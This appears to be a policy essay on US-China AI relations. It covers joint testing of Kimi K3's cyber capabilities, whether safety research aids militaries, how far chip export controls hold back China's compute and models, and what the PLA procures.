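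In July CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

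By publishing the results, the American and British governments gave the PLA a rough measure of the American lead in automated hacking. But the comparison gave only an average for the American models, without naming them, so it doesn't show which one is strongest. Officials apparently thought the rest was safe to publish, or wanted Beijing to know it. The gap in hacking was much wider than on general tests. By October top Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind on those, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate in China Daily, though newer Chinese models had come out by then.

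Public testing reduces what the two governments would need to exchange. China gets the results of American tests on Chinese open models without giving anything in return, and it can run its own tests on any American model with public weights. Neither government can get results this way for models that the other country's developers have not released. Those results would give the earliest warning of danger, but they would also reveal the most about a rival's strength.

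In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. If so, American testers could benefit from talking to the models' developers, though they would have to question whether the answers were honest.

### Whether safer AI is also a better weapon

Critics of sharing can point out that much of AI safety consists of getting a system to do what its owner wants, which an army wants too, and that no choice of fields in a notice will change this. Developers have used human ratings of a model's answers to train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies, which made models both safer and far more useful. The PLA could use better techniques of this kind to build drones that mistake fewer trucks for tanks, or planning software that officers can rely on under pressure.

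The problem is awkward for diplomats because reliability is a concern the two countries share. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found overlap on it. Reliability therefore looks like an ideal subject for a first meeting, but it may also be one of the more useful subjects to a military.

The argument for sharing safety knowledge anyway is that an unreliable weapon endangers both sides. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be false. Americans would have been safer that night if the Soviet Union had had a better warning system. Likewise, the United States benefits if a Chinese AI system does not mistake a patrol aircraft for an attack.

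This reply is strong in peacetime but weaker in war, when a more accurate weapon is worse for the other side. It also assumes that the PLA will use AI whether or not it is reliable. If Chinese commanders are holding back because they distrust the technology, American help could remove their reason for caution.

American nuclear engineers have long distinguished between two requirements. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. Permissive action links served the "never" requirement, so sharing them gave away little military advantage. Some AI techniques are similar, such as making a system stop when it loses contact with its operator, or detecting when a situation is unlike anything in its training. Guest and Williams list detecting such anomalies among the lower-risk subjects for technical exchange.

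Even these techniques have some military value. A drone that can detect unusual conditions may also detect attempts to deceive it. But the techniques mainly prevent actions that neither government wants, whereas better aim or faster planning mostly helps a military fight. American experts could teach the safety techniques in general terms and leave the PLA to improve its aim and planning by itself.

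## Whether the restrictions hold back Chinese military AI

The United States justifies its restrictions largely by the threat from the PLA, but they risk damaging its talks with China. That risk is hard to defend if the restrictions do little to hold the PLA back, though some harm to the talks may be worth accepting if they hold it back a great deal.

The restrictions hold back Chinese military AI only if they reduce the computing power China can use, the shortage slows the development of China's best AI models, and the delay leaves the PLA with weaker systems. The evidence is good for the first step, mixed for the second and thin for the third.

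### How much computing power China has

Researchers add up chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. An H200 also counts as one unit because it calculates just as fast.

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, but leaves out smuggled chips.

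| What researchers estimated | Estimate | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI computing power, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% | 2022 to October 2026 | Customs records and Chinese production |
| Share owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Sales of leading chips, by buyer |
| Power smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Up to the end of 2025 | Indictments, press reports and simulation |
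| Power Chinese companies could be renting abroad | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | May 2026 | Upper and lower bounds from cloud capacity |
| Huawei's output | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 2026 | Supply of memory for its chips |
| Nvidia's output | 23 million H100-equivalents | 2026 | Estimated chip production |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines an estimate of how many chips smugglers took out of legal supply chains with an estimate of how many were on sale in China. The range is wide because the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. An earlier CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is close to Epoch AI's figure for that year.

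Epoch AI's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's total, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The official Chinese count is lower, at 788 exaflops, or about 800,000 H100s (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), but it dates from June 2025 and presumably leaves out smuggled chips.

China has also been unable to concentrate its chips as American companies have. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an estimate based on satellite images and a model of the site's cooling equipment. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By these figures, Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much computing power as all of China had a year earlier.

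Judging the controls also requires guessing what China would have bought without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue had been coming from China. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that rate, their share of the world's computing power might now be two or three times as large. The controls therefore seem to have reduced the number of chips in China, even counting those smuggled in.

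The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that rented chips could add as little as a third to China's domestic total or more than quadruple it. Chinese companies could rent most of this legally until November 2026, so the controls may have moved much of their computing abroad while reducing the total by far less. The remote-access rule is the first serious attempt to reduce the computing power they rent.

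### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's chips.

Huawei had planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei puts two in each of its current chips, so that meant about 800,000 chips. Either Huawei has expanded much faster than it expected or one of the figures is wrong. Even if the true number were twice Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's output would still be below 8 per cent of Nvidia's.

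The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in September 2025 that SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, would soon have enough capacity. But China makes little of the memory, and the United States restricted foreign supplies in December 2024. Before those controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million chips.

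Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the memory controls will have needed about two years to take full effect. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is making this year, half use a slower kind of memory and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, if it could get high-bandwidth memory only from Chinese factories.

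Large H200 sales would change this quickly. Selling China three million H200s in a year would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, though Nvidia is nowhere near selling that many.

### How far Chinese models lag

A shortage of chips matters to the PLA mainly if it produces worse AI. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and by between four and 14 months, in data that end around January 2026. In May, the Commerce Department's NIST made a similar estimate, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two with questions that developers could not have trained on.

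In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. But the results depend heavily on the test. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

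The gap was much wider in hacking, which matters more to a military. Besides the test on known flaws, British and American testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

The lag is smaller than Chinese developers' shortage of computing power would suggest. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with roughly 16 times as much computing power as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but the difference is so large that even a sizable error would not eliminate it.

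One reason is that developers who are behind can copy the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

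If Kratsios is right, the developer of Kimi K3 found a way around the restrictions, so the model is poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American technology. Enforcing the existing rules could then slow the development of Chinese models more than the rules have so far.

### What Moonshot expects

People familiar with Moonshot gave the most direct evidence on this in November. They said the company usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign providers, so its next flagship, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027 (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026).

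Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

These forecasts come from unnamed people. Moonshot may keep some of its foreign computing power, because the rule still allows smaller rentals. The forecasts are also harder to interpret because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as Washington tightened the chip rules.

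Doubling the time between releases would also increase the average lag without doubling it. Suppose each new Chinese model is four months behind the best American one when it comes out, and falls another month behind every month until the next one is released. With a release every six months, the lag varies between four and 10 months and averages seven. With one release a year, it varies between four and 16 months and averages 10. The lag would grow more if a year's work brought only as much progress as six months' work did before. The next model would then be 10 months behind on the day of its release, and each later one would be further behind.

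Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is only two months more than their average lag since 2023.

### What the PLA buys, and from whom

The best public evidence on the PLA comes from its own procurement notices. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It identifies 1,560 winners and looks closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

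Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were traditional defence suppliers, either state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutes, led by the electronics group CETC. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutes, and two-thirds of them had been founded after 2010.

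The vast majority of these newer companies and institutes are not under US sanctions, according to CSET. BIS would struggle to add them all to the Entity List, which supports the case for controls on China as a whole.

Putting a company on the Entity List does not necessarily stop it from building strong models either. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, saying that it was helping to modernise the Chinese military. In June 2026 the company released GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model in the world at the time, according to CAISI (2026). The House committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. If the company does supply that force, the delay to GLM-5.5 may be the nearest thing yet to a case where restrictions on computing power affected a Chinese military user.

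Contracts show who supplies the PLA, and its requests for proposals show what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests from the same two years, focusing on AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA also wants systems that follow foreign news, assess foreign populations' political views and predict unrest. Many of the projects are quick, fairly cheap experiments with existing technology.

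An older CSET study covered more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, according to The Record's *China’s PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*. More than a third of the AI contracts among them were for autonomous vehicles such as drones. Command systems and automated targeting were the least common purchases.

All of this evidence has the same limits. It excludes the PLA's secret contracts, which probably include its most advanced work. Counting contracts gives a small software order the same weight as a large data centre, and a request for proposals does not show that anyone delivered a working system.

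### American chips and open models in Chinese military work

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the PLA has been asking for advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American ones. It concludes that looser controls would help China build AI for command and targeting.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Chinese military universities had cited Nvidia's A100 chip in recent patent filings, although Washington had restricted it in 2022. One filing, from a university run by the PLA's missile force, described a system for finding targets in overhead images. Reuters could not tell whether the chips had arrived before or after the restriction. Nvidia replied that small numbers of old, second-hand chips gave the PLA nothing new, which may well be true of a university laboratory.

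The PLA can obtain open models without smuggling. In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Since then the PLA has moved towards Chinese models, especially DeepSeek. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Both claims come from the developers, and the Xi'an figures do not show whether the assessments were good.

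A PLA unit can download such a model on the day of its release, so the lag of Chinese civilian models limits what the PLA can use. But the PLA also needs time to test a model, connect it to military data and train officers to use it. If that takes two years and the best Chinese model is seven months behind, the PLA is 31 months behind the American frontier. A restriction that adds three months to the model lag would raise this to 34 months, about a tenth more. American forces are also slow to adopt new models, so the gap between the two militaries depends at least as much on procurement as on chips.

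### Which military uses need a lot of computing power

Many military uses of AI need very little computing power. A small program that recognises vehicles in a drone's camera feed might take 30 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is about a thousandth of what an H200 can do, so a modest chip on the drone is enough. The drone needs its own chip because an enemy may jam its link to a data centre. CSET noted in 2021 that PLA leaders considered their networks particularly vulnerable and might therefore prefer AI that runs on the weapon itself.

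Adapting an existing model also takes little computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. The table compares a small military adaptation with full training runs, using Epoch AI's estimates for the named models. The comparison is based on 758 H200s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 being the number at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies.

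| Task | Operations | Time on 758 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 13-billion-parameter model to 50 million tokens of military text | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 13 seconds (under three hours on a single chip) |
| Training Kimi K2 Thinking (China, 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | About five months |
| Training GPT-5 (US, 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About seven years |
| Training Grok 4 (US, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 53 years |

No chip control could plausibly stop the first of these tasks. The last two require a very large data centre, so the restrictions can affect them. If the PLA needs a model better than any free to download, someone in China has to train it.

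Running many cyber operations at once also takes a lot of computing power. In the test on a simulated network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The two best American models completed the attack in six and seven of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 in one. A PLA unit with a weaker model would therefore need many more attempts for each success, and a shortage of chips would limit how many it could run.

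Some military simulations are better suited to AI chips than others. Calculating the airflow around a hypersonic missile takes enormous computing power, but it mostly uses more precise numbers than AI does, and China has built its own supercomputers for that work. Training a system to command forces by having it fight millions of simulated battles is better suited to AI chips and could use thousands of them.

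Language models for staff officers fall in between. Chinese models can already help with intelligence analysis and planning, but their power use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment, according to a Chinese translation of CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). A headquarters near the front cannot easily run a model that needs a rack of servers. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei is less far behind Nvidia on that measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best new chip may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar.

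The Chinese government can also give the PLA first claim on scarce chips. One per cent of the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025 would be 20,000, enough to train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking in about a week. A general shortage would then affect online shops and start-ups long before it affected the armed forces. This argument is weaker for the private suppliers in CSET's data, which have to compete for chips like other companies, and for the civilian models that the PLA adapts.

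### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters say the controls buy time. China is short of computing power, its own chip production is far behind, and demand keeps growing as models become larger. They expect the effect on the PLA to be greatest in the future, when armed forces depend on large numbers of advanced AI agents and a small program on a drone is no longer enough.

Critics reply that the controls mainly speed up China's replacement of American chips. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, though Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* casts doubt on whether it can get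 enough manufacturing capacity and memory.

Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's products are also helping to improve Chinese chips, because they have to work with Huawei's software and find and report its faults. Nvidia's own software became so good in the same way. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

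Training is still the hard part of replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek V4 did use Huawei chips for some of its training, but Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei has not specified whether that included the expensive first stage.

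It is also unclear how much of this substitution the controls have caused. Chinese leaders regard dependence on foreign AI technology as a security risk in itself, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Beijing has held back purchases of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed the sales. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls.

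The two readings are partly about different rules. Controls on finished chips create customers for Huawei, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them. If Washington kept the controls on finished chips but relaxed those on memory and machines, it would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the means to supply it. Epoch AI expects that, with both sets of controls in place, Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia in per-chip performance until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 will be 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

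### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Huawei's AI chip production in 2027 will be an early test of whether the controls limit supply, because the stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. If output in H100-equivalents stalls or falls, the controls are working as a limit. If output doubles again with Chinese memory, that memory is replacing foreign supplies faster than Epoch AI's model allows.

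Release dates will offer another test after 17 February 2027, when existing data centres have to comply with the remote-access rule. The test would compare Moonshot, which depends on foreign computing power, with Chinese developers that mostly use chips in China. If only Moonshot slows down, the rule is the likely cause. If they all slow down, American defences against distillation may matter more. If a Chinese developer trained a near-frontier model entirely on Chinese chips, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

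Neither test would measure the effect on the PLA. To do that, researchers would have to search its tenders for signs of shortage, such as cancelled projects, rising prices or requests for large groups of chips that no supplier can fill. If the tenders replaced Nvidia chips with Huawei ones but kept the same size and schedule, that would suggest the controls had changed little besides the PLA's supplier. CSET's data stop at the end of 2024, before the memory shortage and the remote-access rule, so nobody has yet published this comparison.
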